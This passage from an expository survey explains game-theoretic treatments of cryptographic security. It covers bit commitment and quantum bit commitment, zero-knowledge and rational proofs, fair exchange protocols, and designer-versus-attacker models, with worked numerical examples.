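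Here, though, the sender doesn't need such a convenient opponent. He can commit to 0 in every run, whatever his real bit b is, or to 1 if the attack works only with a 1, and still open the commitment as he pleases. What the receiver sees is then independent of b, so even the best D is right exactly half the time. The argument works for any attack on binding, because a sender who can open both ways doesn't need to commit to his real bit. The equivalence therefore seems to depend less on convenient guess algorithms than it does for OT. The general objection to choosing these algorithms freely comes up with the millionaires' problem.

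The theorem depends much more on the parties being able to quit without penalty. As in the OT game, a scheme with occasional errors could pass if an aborted run counted as a failure, which here would set *suc* to 0. With the empty commitment, the receiver would then lower *amb* from 1 to 0 by quitting, but also lower *suc* from 1 to 0, so her choice would depend on how she weighed the two. The sender would still quit a scheme that exposed his bit, since he doesn't care about *suc*.

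In many uses of commitment, it is unrealistic to assume that a party can quit without a loss. For example, an auctioneer who reads a sealed bid early and then abandons the auction loses a sale. A more familiar problem is a sender who refuses to open the commitment, especially in coin tossing, where he may refuse only when he dislikes the result. The 2013 game counts such a refusal as a success and treats it as harming nobody.

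Oddly, the sender also doesn't mind whether his commitment opens, though a bidder who has made the best offer would want it to. Higo and colleagues can leave this preference out because the receiver already has it, and one party with a reason to deviate is enough to prevent an equilibrium. If the receiver lacked it too, a scheme in which no opening succeeded would count as secure.

As in the earlier games, any cost of taking part would make staying out the better choice. *Game-Theoretic Security of Commitment Protocols under a Realistic Cost Model* points out that the 2013 equivalence assumes free communication and computation.

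Higo and colleagues remark at the end of their paper that no practical application of the game-theoretic formulation was known. This is unsurprising, because the two definitions are equivalent. A designer who adopts the new one can use exactly the same schemes as before, with the same number of messages and the same computing time. The theorem explains the standard definition by showing that hiding, binding and correctness together are what parties with these preferences would insist on, however strongly they hold each preference.

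In their joint 2016 paper, Higo and colleagues apply this treatment to OT, so the OT theorem also uses plain Nash equilibrium and no longer needs the weighted sum.

### Quantum bit commitment

A large enough quantum computer could break the binding of Pedersen's scheme by finding the secret exponent. Cryptographers have also tried to use quantum physics to build commitments that need no assumption about computing power. *A Simple Voting Protocol on Quantum Blockchain* (Sun, Wang and Kulicki, 2018) traces the first such scheme to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard in 1984. In a simple version, the sender commits to 0 by sending, say, twenty photons, each polarised vertically or horizontally at random. To commit to 1, he uses the two diagonal directions instead. The receiver cannot tell the difference, because any measurement gives equally random results in both cases. She stores the photons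 until the sender opens the commitment by listing their directions, then checks each one. If he prepared the photons for one bit and claims the other, each photon passes with probability 1/2, so all twenty pass about one time in a million.

The committer can cheat by preparing twenty entangled pairs, keeping one photon of each pair and sending the other. Measuring both photons of a pair along the same direction gives matching results. When it is time to open, he chooses a bit, measures his own photons along the corresponding directions and learns what the receiver will find, so he passes the check every time.

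Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and H. F. Chau, proved in 1997 that no quantum bit commitment scheme can be unconditionally secure. The definitions in *Lottery and Auction on Quantum Blockchain* (Sun, Kulicki and Sopek, 2020) make the reason fairly easy to see. A scheme hides the bit if the receiver's part of the joint quantum system is in the same state for 0 and for 1. It binds the sender if he cannot turn a commitment to 0 into a commitment to 1 by acting on his part alone. But if two fully specified joint states look the same from the receiver's side, the sender can always turn one into the other from his side, so a perfectly hiding scheme cannot be binding.

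Imperfect hiding does not make the scheme binding either. *Modeling Bit Commitment Binding Failure*, a tutorial for the quantum software library toqito, analyzes a scheme with a single photon that should be polarized vertically for 0 and at 45 degrees for 1. A cheating sender can send a photon at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two, which passes either test with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854. A photon prepared honestly for one of the bits would pass a randomly chosen test with probability 0.75. As hiding approaches perfection, the sender's chance of cheating successfully approaches 1.

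Treating the parties as rational does not help if they have only the preferences of the 2013 game, because either the cheat gains by attacking or the victim gains by quitting. The parties need another preference, and the natural candidate is to avoid being caught cheating. In *Cheat Sensitive Quantum Bit Commitment*, Lucien Hardy and Adrian Kent designed a scheme in which the receiver risks detection by extracting any information about the bit before the opening. This risk can deter cheating only if detection has consequences.

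Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Game theoretic security of quantum bit commitment*, proposed a quantum scheme meant to be secure in the game-theoretic sense. Sun and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, class the scheme as cheat-sensitive and say that all cheat-sensitive schemes are flawed unless some mechanism punishes cheats. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis and improvement of "Game theoretic security of quantum bit commitment"*, analysed the scheme's weaknesses and proposed a modified version.

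## Zero-knowledge proofs: a prover who may bluff and a verifier who may pry

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover may be bluffing about knowing a secret, and the verifier may hope to learn it. Caballero-Gil and colleagues used the same payoffs as for bit commitment. If the prover convinces the verifier without knowing the secret, or the verifier obtains it, the cheater gains u and the other party loses k·u. They again assumed that cheating always works, so both parties do better by cheating. In a real proof, one can calculate how often a bluff fails and use that rate to work out when bluffing benefits the prover.

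### When a bluff is a losing bet

The numbers are simplest in Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's proof for graph isomorphism. Two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are public. The prover's secret is a way of renumbering the dots of G₀ that turns it into G₁. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover renumbers the dots of G₁ at random and sends the resulting graph, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks how to get to H either from G₀ or from G₁.
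3. The prover shows her that renumbering, and she checks it.

Suppose G₀ has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and G₁ has the edges 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The secret renumbering sends 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3. The prover swaps 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 in G₁, so H has the edges 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. If the verifier asks about G₁, he shows her the swaps. If she asks about G₀, he shows her the secret combined with the swaps, which sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2. Either answer alone is a random renumbering. With both, she could recover the secret by tracing each dot through H, for example from dot 1 of G₀ to dot 3 of H and back to dot 2 of G₁.

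Anyone who can answer both questions about the same H can therefore work out the secret. A bluffer can prepare for only one of them, so he survives a round with probability 1/2 and t rounds with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If success is worth g to him and getting caught costs him c, his expected payoff is

g·2⁻ᵗ − c·(1 − 2⁻ᵗ),

which is negative once 2ᵗ exceeds 1 + g/c. For a prize of 1,000 and a penalty of 1, nine rounds leave the bluff worth about 0.96, and ten rounds make it worth −0.02. A prize of a million takes twenty rounds. The three-colouring proof needs more, because a bluffer survives each round with probability up to 0.9 if the graph has ten edges. For the prize of 1,000, that means 66 rounds.

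Ten rounds are not enough for cryptographic security, because they leave a cheating prover a 1/1024 chance of success however long the keys are, and a constant chance is not negligible. Using log₂ n rounds, where n is the security parameter, is not enough either, since the chance would then be 1/n. The number of rounds has to grow faster than log n. Katz, Horvitz and colleagues (2004) note in *Lecture 21* that for three-colouring this number has to be multiplied by the number of edges. For the isomorphism proof, a designer might use 128 rounds with 128-bit keys.

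Ten rounds can replace 128 only if failed bluffs are penalized. Without a penalty, a bluff has a positive expected payoff for any number of rounds, and a bluffer facing ten rounds succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. The penalty must also be hard to avoid. A bluffer who gets a question he can't answer can drop the connection and blame the network, which lets him escape the penalty unless dropped connections are penalized too. But penalizing them as heavily as wrong answers would also punish honest provers with bad connections.

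### Guessing which secret the prover used

The 2007 payoff for the verifier has a different fault. It rewards her only for obtaining the whole secret. If a login proof revealed half of a long key, and the other half were too long to guess, her payoff would be zero. This payoff roughly matches what Feige and Shamir, in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols*, call witness hiding. A witness is any secret that proves the statement, such as a colouring or a renumbering. A proof is witness hiding if taking part does not help the verifier compute a witness she couldn't compute before. Feige and Shamir state that such a proof may leak partial information.

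The guessing games for oblivious transfer (OT) and for computing functions suggest a stricter test. A statement has two witnesses, and a fair coin decides which one the prover uses. The verifier is given both witnesses, may run any efficient program, and then guesses which one he used. Her payoff is γ·(P − ½), where P is her probability of guessing right.

Feige and Shamir call a proof witness indistinguishable if no efficient verifier can tell apart proofs that use different witnesses, even if she knows every witness. As in the fail-stop privacy game, we can turn a program that tells these proofs apart into a guess that beats a coin toss, and vice versa. So a proof is witness indistinguishable exactly when, for every pair of witnesses, the verifier can gain at most a negligible amount over following the protocol and guessing at random.

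This game also covers the theft of a whole secret, provided the statement has at least two independent witnesses. Feige and Shamir's proof can use square roots, as in Rabin's OT. Suppose the prover shows that he knows a square root of 4 modulo 15, and some verifier can extract a root from the proof. Someone who wants to factor 15 could pick the root 2 and act as the prover. The proof hides which root he used, so half the time she extracts 7 or 8 instead of 2 or 13, and either 7 or 8 gives him a factor. For large numbers, extracting a root is therefore as hard as factoring.

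### What the guessing game misses

If a statement has only one witness, the verifier has nothing to guess. Katz and colleagues give an example with a one-to-one function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert. To show that the x with f(x) = y starts with the bit 0, the prover sends x.

The eleven powers of 2 modulo 23 give a small example. Suppose the prover wants to show that 16 is 2 raised to an exponent no larger than 5. He sends the exponent, 4, and the verifier checks that 2⁴ = 16. No other exponent from 0 to 10 gives 16, so both candidates in the guessing game are 4 and she guesses right exactly half the time. The proof therefore passes the guessing-game test even though it reveals the whole secret. It is not zero-knowledge, because a simulator given only 16 would have to find the exponent itself, and no efficient program is believed able to do that in a large group.

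Every zero-knowledge proof is also witness indistinguishable. The simulator works without a witness, so its output cannot depend on which one the prover has. Real conversations look like that output whichever witness the prover uses, so they also look like each other.

A proof can be witness indistinguishable without being zero-knowledge even when there are many witnesses. The three-colouring proof is an example when its rounds are run in parallel to save time. The prover sends all the locked colourings at once, the verifier names one edge in each, and the prover reveals the colours at the ends of those edges together. This version is still witness indistinguishable. But Justin Holmgren, Alex Lombardi and Ron Rothblum proved in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* that it is not zero-knowledge with a suitable commitment scheme, assuming that a standard lattice problem is hard. Oded Goldreich,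 one of the protocol's inventors, notes in his comments on their paper that it might still be zero-knowledge with a different commitment scheme.

The cheating verifier in this case computes her edges from the prover's commitments instead of picking them at random. She uses a public hash function, which turns its input into a short, random-looking string. Anyone who later sees the record can check that she did so, and for a well-chosen hash function nobody could have produced such a record for a graph that has no colouring. A simulator that could fake the record without a colouring would presumably also succeed on graphs that have none, since it can't tell the two kinds of graph apart. So the verifier leaves with a proof that she can show to other people and couldn't have made alone. She might value that a great deal, for example if the prover wanted to keep the matter between them. The guessing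 game doesn't reward her for having this proof, because the record is equally convincing whichever colouring the prover used.

Zero-knowledge protects the prover whatever the verifier wants from a conversation, but only for one conversation at a time. Feige and Shamir constructed a proof that is zero-knowledge in a single run but not in two simultaneous ones. The prover knows a secret exponent, and the verifier begins by saying whether she knows it too. If she says no, he gives her an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that he knows it. If she says yes, she must prove it to him, and he then sends her the exponent. A single run is harmless, since he tells her only what she has shown she knows. But if she talks to two copies of the prover at once, she can say no to one and yes to the other, and pass the first copy's proof on to the second, which then sends her the exponent. Witness indistinguishability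 still holds under any efficient mixture of simultaneous runs, but it would not protect the prover here, because the exponent is the only witness.

There appears to be no published theorem that equates zero-knowledge with an equilibrium between a prover and a verifier. The exact equivalences of Higo and colleagues cover OT and commitment. The closest result is in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, where Halpern and Pass (2010) showed that a variant of simulation-based security is equivalent to preserving equilibria across a whole class of games. It makes sense that a whole class is needed, because a single payoff rewards only one use of the conversation, while a simulator rules out every use. In *暗号技術に対するゲーム理論的なアプローチ*, a talk on game-theoretic approaches to cryptography, Yasunaga (2017) still listed a game-theoretic reading of simulation-based security as a hope for future work.

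### Paying the prover for the right answer

Payoffs have been more useful for soundness, where the verifier can pay the prover. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) consider an all-powerful prover who wants as much money as possible and an honest verifier with limited computing power. She pays him according to a fixed rule and trusts his answer without checking it, because a wrong answer would earn him less on average.

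Suppose the verifier wants to know whether a graph has a three-colouring. She could offer the prover 1 for a valid colouring and ½ for saying that none exists. If there is a colouring, he earns more by sending it. If there isn't, he can't earn the 1, so he says so and takes the ½. She can then conclude from his answer that no colouring exists, although she could not have checked this herself.

For harder questions, Azar and Micali use a scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasters so that they report what they really believe. Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts in 1950. In a version shifted to avoid negative payments, a forecaster who gives an event the probability q receives 4q − 2q² if it happens and 2 − 2q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected payment is

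2 − 2p + 2p² − 2(q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = p. A forecaster who is off by 0.1 loses 0.02 on average.

For example, a verifier can pay a prover, say a cloud server, this way to evaluate a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if at least t of its m inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The prover only states the output. The verifier treats "1" as a forecast that a randomly chosen input is 1 with probability t/m, and "0" as a forecast of (t − 1)/m. She then looks at one random input and pays by Brier's rule. The true share of ones is always closer to the forecast for the correct output, so the prover earns more on average by stating that output. With four inputs, a threshold of three and exactly three ones, the payments are as follows.

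| Server states | Forecast | Payment if the input is 1 | Payment if it is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 1 (true) | 3/4 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.625 |
| Output is 0 (false) | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lie costs the server 0.125, and the verifier has read only one input.

In Azar and Micali's main example, the prover reports how many of the 2ⁿ settings of n yes-or-no variables make a logical formula true. The verifier tries one random setting and pays him according to how well his number predicted the result. Under standard assumptions, a single message from a paid prover can settle some questions that a single message in an ordinary proof cannot. This advantage disappears if both kinds of proof can use many rounds.

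The incentive to answer honestly can be tiny. In the gate, a wrong answer can cost as little as 2/m². If the gate takes a majority vote of 1,000 inputs and exactly 501 are ones, the server earns about 1.5 whether or not it lies, and lying costs it only two millionths. To make that lie cost 1, the verifier would have to multiply every payment by 500,000 and pay about 750,000 for an honest answer. In the counting example with 100 variables, a count that is off by one costs the prover about 10⁻⁶⁰, too little to matter in a computational Nash equilibrium. Later definitions therefore require a wrong answer to cost more than a negligible amount. Azar's thesis, *Super efficient rational proofs* (2013), describes proofs in which the verifier runs in logarithmic time and can impose a large penalty for lying with only a polynomial budget.

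A rational proof guarantees a correct answer only if the prover cares about nothing but this payment. Someone can get a wrong answer by bribing him with more than he would lose by lying. An ordinary proof doesn't have this weakness, because its soundness doesn't depend on what the prover wants. Rational proofs also don't guarantee secrecy. In the colouring example, the verifier learns the colouring itself.

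### A verifier who would rather pay less

Azar and Micali assume that the verifier is honest, even though she pays the prover. Inasawa and Yasunaga (2017), in *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers*, asked what she would do if she wanted to pay as little as possible for the right answer. They studied a protocol by Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald for circuits of threshold gates, where some gates take the outputs of others as inputs. The prover states the output of the last gate, and the verifier picks one of that gate's inputs at random. If that input comes from another gate, the prover states that gate's output, and they continue in this way until the verifier picks an input of the whole circuit. She pays the prover for each gate they go through.

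The server's report about a lower gate also determines its pay for the gate above, which could tempt it to lie. To prevent this, the payment gives each level of the circuit much more weight than the level above it, 33 times as much if the gates have four inputs.

The server can't tell whether the verifier's choices are random, and the verifier can exploit this in two ways. She can reach an input of the circuit as early as possible, so that she pays for fewer gates. She can also choose gates with low payments. Inasawa and Yasunaga's example has two gates with four inputs each. The first has a threshold of 2 and only zeros as inputs, and the second has a threshold of 1 and only ones. The server answers truthfully for both gates, and each answer counts as a forecast of 1/4. Before weighting, the expected payment is 15/8 for the first gate and 7/8 for the second. Choosing between them with a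 fair coin would cost her 11/8 on average, so she saves 1/2 by always choosing the second.

A verifier who cheats can also remove the server's incentive to tell the truth. In the table above, a verifier who always looks at the one input that is 0 pays 0.875 for the true answer, instead of 1.625 on average. A server that expects this earns more by lying, since it then collects 1.5.

Inasawa and Yasunaga's remedy is to have both parties choose the path. For each gate, the server commits to a random number a, and then the verifier chooses a number b. The remainder when a + b is divided by m determines which input comes next. For example, if m = 4, a = 7 and b = 6, the remainder is 1. The verifier can't control the path because she doesn't know a when she chooses b, and the server can't because it committed to a before seeing b.

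Ordinary commitments would take the verifier too long to check, so they use a hash function and treat it as a random oracle, an ideal function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. For three gates, the server picks a₃, hashes it to get a₂, hashes that to get a₁, and sends the hash of a₁. This one value commits it to all three numbers. The whole protocol then takes three messages:

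1. The server sends the answer and the commitment.
2. The verifier sends all her numbers at once.
3. The server reveals a₃ and the outputs of the gates along the path.

If the hashes don't match, the server gets nothing. Inasawa and Yasunaga proved that following this protocol is a computational Nash equilibrium for both parties, and that any server giving wrong answers with non-negligible probability loses a non-negligible amount. They left open whether a protocol could avoid the random oracle or use fewer than three messages.

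Rational proofs still assume that the verifier pays what the rule requires, but a real one might take the answer and leave. Campanelli and Datta, in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, suggest using smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold the money and release it automatically. A contract works best if the prover can send one message and leave, but the known rational proofs for non-trivial computations need several rounds. Earlier, Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2023) presented the first practical rational proof scheme for polynomial-time computations that is secure against provers with limited computing power.

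The usual way to remove the rounds is the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover computes the verifier's random choices by hashing the conversation so far. Campanelli and Datta tried it on two well-known rational proofs, and both proofs lost their guarantee. The verifier in these proofs reads only a few positions of a long input, and the hash does not cover the rest. A cheating prover can therefore reuse an honest proof for another input that differs only in a position she never reads. If the question is whether the number of ones is odd, that change makes the answer false, but he still collects the full reward. Adding a short digest of the whole input to the hash stops this attack. But a cheating prover can still fix the input and search for a function and a false result that earn him nearly as much as an honest proof would.

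## Exchanging results: a payoff for being the only one who learns

In the games for oblivious transfer (OT) and bit commitment, a party that quits harms nobody, and neither game has a term for exclusiveness, the wish that the other party not get the result. But when two parties exchange results, the obvious way to cheat is to quit at the right moment. Suppose two drilling firms each know whether there is oil under their own half of a field, and they agree to swap findings. If the first firm sends its finding first, the second has what it wanted and can quit without sending its own. The documentation of PRISM, a program for checking protocols automatically, describes the same problem for contracts signed online, where one side has to commit itself first unless a trusted third party takes part in every communication.

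### The fairness game

Asharov and colleagues turned this into another fail-stop game, in which one party's payoff is always 0. The other party gets 1 if only it outputs the right result, −1 if only its opponent does, and 0 if both or neither do. If this party quits, it may guess the result by any efficient method, while its opponent guesses by a rule that is part of the protocol. A protocol is fair if always continuing is a computational Nash equilibrium, whichever party's payoff is fixed at 0.

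Each party's input is a fair coin toss between two values that both parties know, such as "oil" and "no oil". A party's own input must also leave it with two possible results. The swap meets this condition, but the merger question does not, because a firm that says no already knows the result. (The printed condition varies the party's own input instead of the other's. That would exclude even a swap, so it is presumably a slip.)

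The cases in which both parties are right cancel out, so a party's expected payoff is simply

P(it is right) − P(the other is right).

If both firms complete the swap, each has an expected payoff of 1 − 1 = 0. If the second firm quits after reading the first firm's message, it is always right and the first firm is right half the time, so the second firm's expected payoff is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The second firm therefore gains by quitting, which makes the simple swap unfair.

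### Partial knowledge and gradual release

Asharov and colleagues reject defining a protocol as fair if one party learns its result exactly when the other does, because this definition ignores partial knowledge. Suppose a protocol has given the second firm a hint that is right three times out of four, and has given the first firm nothing yet. Neither firm knows the answer for certain, but the second can quit and expect a payoff of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

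Cryptographers had long tried to make exchanges fairer by releasing secrets gradually. If two parties swap long keys one bit at a time, neither is ever more than one bit ahead, provided both know equally little at the start. But if the second party already knows that the first party's key is either 1011 or 1001, it learns nothing from the first two bits and the whole key from the third. The fairness game uses known pairs of inputs to put the two parties in equal positions, and with such pairs a bit-by-bit exchange is as unfair as the simple swap.

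The firms do better by exchanging noisy hints, such as 100 messages that slowly raise each firm's chance of being right from 1/2 to 1. Whoever has just received a message is slightly ahead, by about 0.005 if the steps are equal. Fairness in the game requires this lead to be negligible in every round. Asharov and colleagues call this requirement limited gradual release, to distinguish it from older gradual release, in which the lead is small but not negligible. They proved that a protocol is fair in the cryptographic sense described next if and only if it has this property. The main idea is that a party that quits in a given round earns exactly its lead in that round.

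The cryptographic version replaces the rational party with an arbitrary attacker. The attacker sees one party's view and can stop the run at any time by naming a result, after which the other party guesses by the prescribed rule. The scores are again 1, −1 and 0, and the protocol is fair if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible expected score. This is equivalent to the game-theoretic definition because honest parties have an expected score of about 0, so an attacker's strategy with an expected score of 0.1 is also a deviation that gains about 0.1.

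Asharov and colleagues state this equivalence for correct protocols, in which both parties nearly always get the right result. Their next theorem shows that no such protocol is fair, so the equivalence as stated covers no fair protocol. But the proof uses correctness only to show that honest parties have an expected payoff of 0, which also holds if both are right equally often. The equivalence therefore extends to the less reliable protocols that can be fair.

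They also give a simulation-based definition, which implies the others. In it, a trusted party hands out results that may be wrong, as long as the honest party is right at least as often as the attacker could be. With two candidates, a value that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since the attacker can output the other candidate. The definition therefore measures how far the attacker's success rate is from one half, in either direction.

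All these definitions are weaker than the usual cryptographic one, which requires that in almost every run either both parties learn the result or neither does. In the fairness game, one party may learn the result alone in some runs if the other does so equally often.

### Nobody can be right much more than half the time

Before the first message, each party can only guess and is right with probability 1/2. In a fair protocol, each message can lift its recipient at most a negligible amount μ above the other party's current chance. After i rounds of two messages, no party's chance exceeds

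1/2 + 2i·μ.

With μ = 2⁻⁸⁰ and a million rounds, the increase is less than 10⁻¹⁷. The number of rounds can grow only polynomially, so the total increase stays negligible. Asharov and colleagues conclude that no fair protocol lets both parties be right with probability noticeably above one half. This holds even if the parties send messages simultaneously, or if only the average number of rounds is polynomial. Cleve proved in 1986 that the stricter cryptographic notion of fairness is impossible in general.

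The argument also gives a lower bound on the gain from quitting a reliable protocol. If both firms are certain of the result after 100 alternating messages, their chances of guessing it correctly must rise from 1/2 to 1 in at most 99 steps. At least one step must therefore add 0.005 or more, and the firm that receives that message can quit and keep the advantage. With 10,000 messages, the guaranteed gain from quitting falls to about 0.00005, which is small but not negligible in the technical sense.

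The bound applies to each party separately, so it also rules out an example from the same paper, a fair protocol in which both parties are right roughly three-quarters of the time.

### Fair protocols up to one half

For every probability α from 0 to 1/2, Asharov and colleagues constructed a fair protocol in which both parties are right with probability α. It first computes a deliberately unreliable function:

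1. With probability 2α, the two parties share the same fate. A fair coin decides whether both get the true result or both get the false one.
2. Otherwise, exactly one party gets the true result, and a fair coin decides which.

The parties compute this function with a protocol that is secure with abort. If one party quits before the other has received its value, the other picks one of its two possible results at random.

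The table shows the outcomes for α = 1/2 and α = 1/4, and what happens if the first firm takes its value and quits before the second gets one.

| Outcome | α = 1/2, nobody quits | α = 1/4, nobody quits | Either protocol, first firm quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both wrong | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the first firm right | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the second firm right | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

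The first firm's expected payoff is 0 in every column. The value it receives is true half the time, so the firm learns nothing from it about the second firm's finding. The first firm can't do better by quitting only when it sees "oil", or by outputting the opposite of what it received, because it would still be right half the time. The second firm is also right half the time, whether it gets its value or has to guess.

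The protocol works only if this ignorance lasts until the end of the run. If the two possible results were passwords that the first firm could try immediately, it would know the true result whichever one it received, and it could quit with an expected payoff of 1/2.

At α = 1/4, the protocol achieves nothing, because two firms that never communicate and just toss coins produce the same four probabilities. At α = 1/2, each firm is still right only half the time, but the two are right or wrong together, so the protocol correlates their answers without helping them find the oil. Asharov and colleagues suggest using it to toss two correlated coins, which separate work proved impossible under the standard definition when a party may quit. *Defendable Security in Interaction Protocols* summarises the two results well when it says that no protocol is both fair and effective, but that fairness without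 effectiveness is possible.

### When both parties want the result

Groce and Katz traced the impossibility to the payoffs. In the fairness game, parties do as well by guessing as by computing, so they would be indifferent even to a trusted person who gave both of them the result. Groce and Katz therefore allow more general payoffs:

- a if both parties are right,
- b if only this party is right,
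- c if only the other party is right,
- d if both are wrong.

They assume b > a ≥ d ≥ c, and each party can have its own numbers. Their condition concerns an ideal version in which a trusted person gives both parties their results or, if someone quits, gives neither anything. Each party must have a way to guess after the other quits, chosen so that both parties do strictly better by taking part than by quitting, whatever their inputs. If this condition holds, some protocol without a trusted person gives both parties the right result, except with negligible probability, and following it is a computational Nash equilibrium.

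Their example is a protocol that tells two parties whether their random bits differ, which amounts to a swap. They keep b = 1, c = −1 and d = 0 from the fairness game but set a = 1/2. A party that takes part in the ideal version gets 1/2. If it quits, both parties guess independently and it expects

1/4 × (1/2 + 1 − 1 + 0) = 1/8.

Taking part is better, so the condition holds. With the other payoffs unchanged, it holds for any positive a, because quitting then gives a payoff of only a/4.

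### Hiding the round that matters

The protocol hides the moment at which the parties learn the result, much as Halpern and Teague hid the last round of secret sharing. It works as follows:

1. The firms use a standard secure protocol to pick a secret round i*. Each round, if the earlier ones were not chosen, is chosen with probability p.
2. The same protocol prepares a value for each firm in each round. Before round i*, the values are fakes, drawn from the distribution that the firm would use to guess. From round i* on, they are the true result.
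3. The protocol splits every value into two random-looking shares and gives one to each firm.
4. In each round, the second firm sends the share that the first needs to read its value, and then the first does the same for the second.
5. If one firm quits, the other outputs the last value it read, or guesses if it has not read any.

The second firm gains nothing by quitting because the first is always ahead of it. The first firm would like to quit in round i*, when it has the true result and the second still has a fake, but it can't tell the true result from a fake. If it quits too early, it ends up with little more than a guess.

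Let u be the most that a party can expect from quitting in the ideal version, and let q be the smallest probability with which its guessing rule picks any particular result. Groce and Katz first adjust the rule so that every result has some chance, which makes q positive. They then show that the first firm has no reason to quit if

p < q·(a − u)/(b − u).

In the example, q = 1/2, a = 1/2, b = 1 and u = 1/8, so p must be below 3/14, or about 0.21. Suppose p = 1/5 and the first firm quits in round 1 after reading its value. That value is true with probability 1/5 and otherwise random, so the firm is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second firm guesses and is right half the time. The first firm's expected payoff is

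0.3 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.25,

which is half of what it gets by continuing. In a later round, the general bound limits the payoff from quitting to 0.475 if the second firm has not yet received the true result. If it has, the first firm has nothing left to gain. With 128 rounds, the chance that the true result never arrives is less than one in a trillion.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the protocol is unfair by the standards of the fairness game. In that game, the first firm would gain 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 by quitting in round 1. Groce and Katz leave this advantage in place but make it unprofitable, because a firm that quits also risks losing the 1/2 it would get if both were right. The smaller that reward, the smaller p has to be. For a = 0.1, the true result arrives after at least 26 rounds on average, and for a = 0.01, after at least 266. At a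 = 0, the case Asharov and colleagues studied, the bound on p is zero and the construction fails.

The designer also has to know the payoffs fairly well. Suppose the first firm actually values being the only one right at 2, not 1. Quitting the ideal version then gives it 0.375, so the condition still holds and some protocol would work. But in the protocol with p = 1/5, the firm expects 0.55 from quitting in round 1, so it quits.

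Groce and Katz extended the theorem to malicious parties by adding a tag to every share so that the recipient notices any change. A malicious party can also lie about its input, so the condition becomes stricter, and telling the trusted person the truth must be strictly better than any lie. Their own example fails this test, as does Shoham and Tennenholtz's question of whether the number of ones is even, because only the liar ends up with the right answer. The liar earns 1 instead of 1/2 without needing to quit. The firms could prevent such lies if each finding carried a signature from an independent laboratory and the protocol rejected unsigned inputs.

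Groce and Katz conjectured a partial converse for malicious parties: if such a protocol exists, then either their condition holds or the function can be computed with complete fairness in the cryptographic sense. Complete fairness alone does not give a party a reason to take part, because if quitting is better even with a trusted person, it is also better under any protocol.

### A designer against an outside attacker

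In all these games, the parties distrust each other. In other settings, the parties are on the same side, for example as two offices of one company, and the danger comes from an outsider who may take over one of their computers. Garay and colleagues model this as a game between a protocol designer and an attacker. The designer first publishes a protocol, and the attacker studies it and then chooses an attack. The honest parties have no payoffs and run the program they are given. The game is zero-sum, so the designer tries to minimize the attacker's best payoff.

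The analysis does not need to consider whether the honest parties would rather quit. The designer can also compare two insecure protocols by which one gives the attacker a lower payoff. Garay and colleagues call a protocol optimal if no other protocol leaves the attacker a noticeably lower payoff. They proved that the optimal protocols are exactly those that the designer can choose in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, up to negligible differences. The usual difficulty with subgame perfection does not arise, because the game has only two moves and both players have unlimited time to choose them. Only the protocol and the attack they choose have to be efficient.

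The attacker's payoff depends on what a simulator would need in order to imitate the attack. The simulator works with a trusted party that computes the result fairly, but it may also make requests that break security. It can ask to see the result for some input without being bound to that input, which breaks privacy, or to replace the honest party's result, which breaks correctness. Each request has an assigned value. The attacker's payoff is the lowest total value of requests with which a simulator can succeed, minus an amount for each party the attacker takes over. The attacker therefore earns nothing for a breach that the simulator doesn't need in order to imitate the attack.

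An attacker who learns the result first and then cuts off the honest party forces the simulator to break either privacy or correctness, and the simulator picks whichever has the lower payoff. Suppose breaking privacy is worth 6 to the attacker, breaking correctness is worth 4, and taking over a party subtracts 1. If everyone knows that the first office gets its result first, the attacker takes over that office and gets 4 − 1 = 3.

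Garay and colleagues improve on this with a coin toss. The two parties first compute shares of the result and a random choice of who will read it first. They then reveal the result in that order. If the attacker stops the run before the shares are ready, the honest party computes the function alone, using a default input for the other party. The attacker has to choose which party to corrupt before the coin toss, so it has only a 1/2 chance of picking the party that reads first. Otherwise, the honest party already has the result when the attacker gets it. The attacker's payoff is therefore at most 4/2 − 1 = 1. For some functions, no protocol can bring the payoff below 1, so this one is optimal.

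For other functions, the designer can remove the profit. Gordon and Katz (2008), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, defined a relaxed kind of security, now called 1/p-security, in which an observer can tell the real protocol from a perfectly fair one with an advantage of at most 1/p. The designer chooses the polynomial p, which is unrelated to the probability in Groce and Katz's protocol. Such protocols exist whenever at least one party has only polynomially many possible inputs or results. Asharov and colleagues object that the definition permits a complete break of security with probability 1/p. If the attacker's payoffs are known, the designer can choose p large enough to make an attack unprofitable. For example, if a break is worth 100 to the attacker and taking over a party costs 1, a break with probability 1/200 brings the attacker 0.5 on average, less than the cost.

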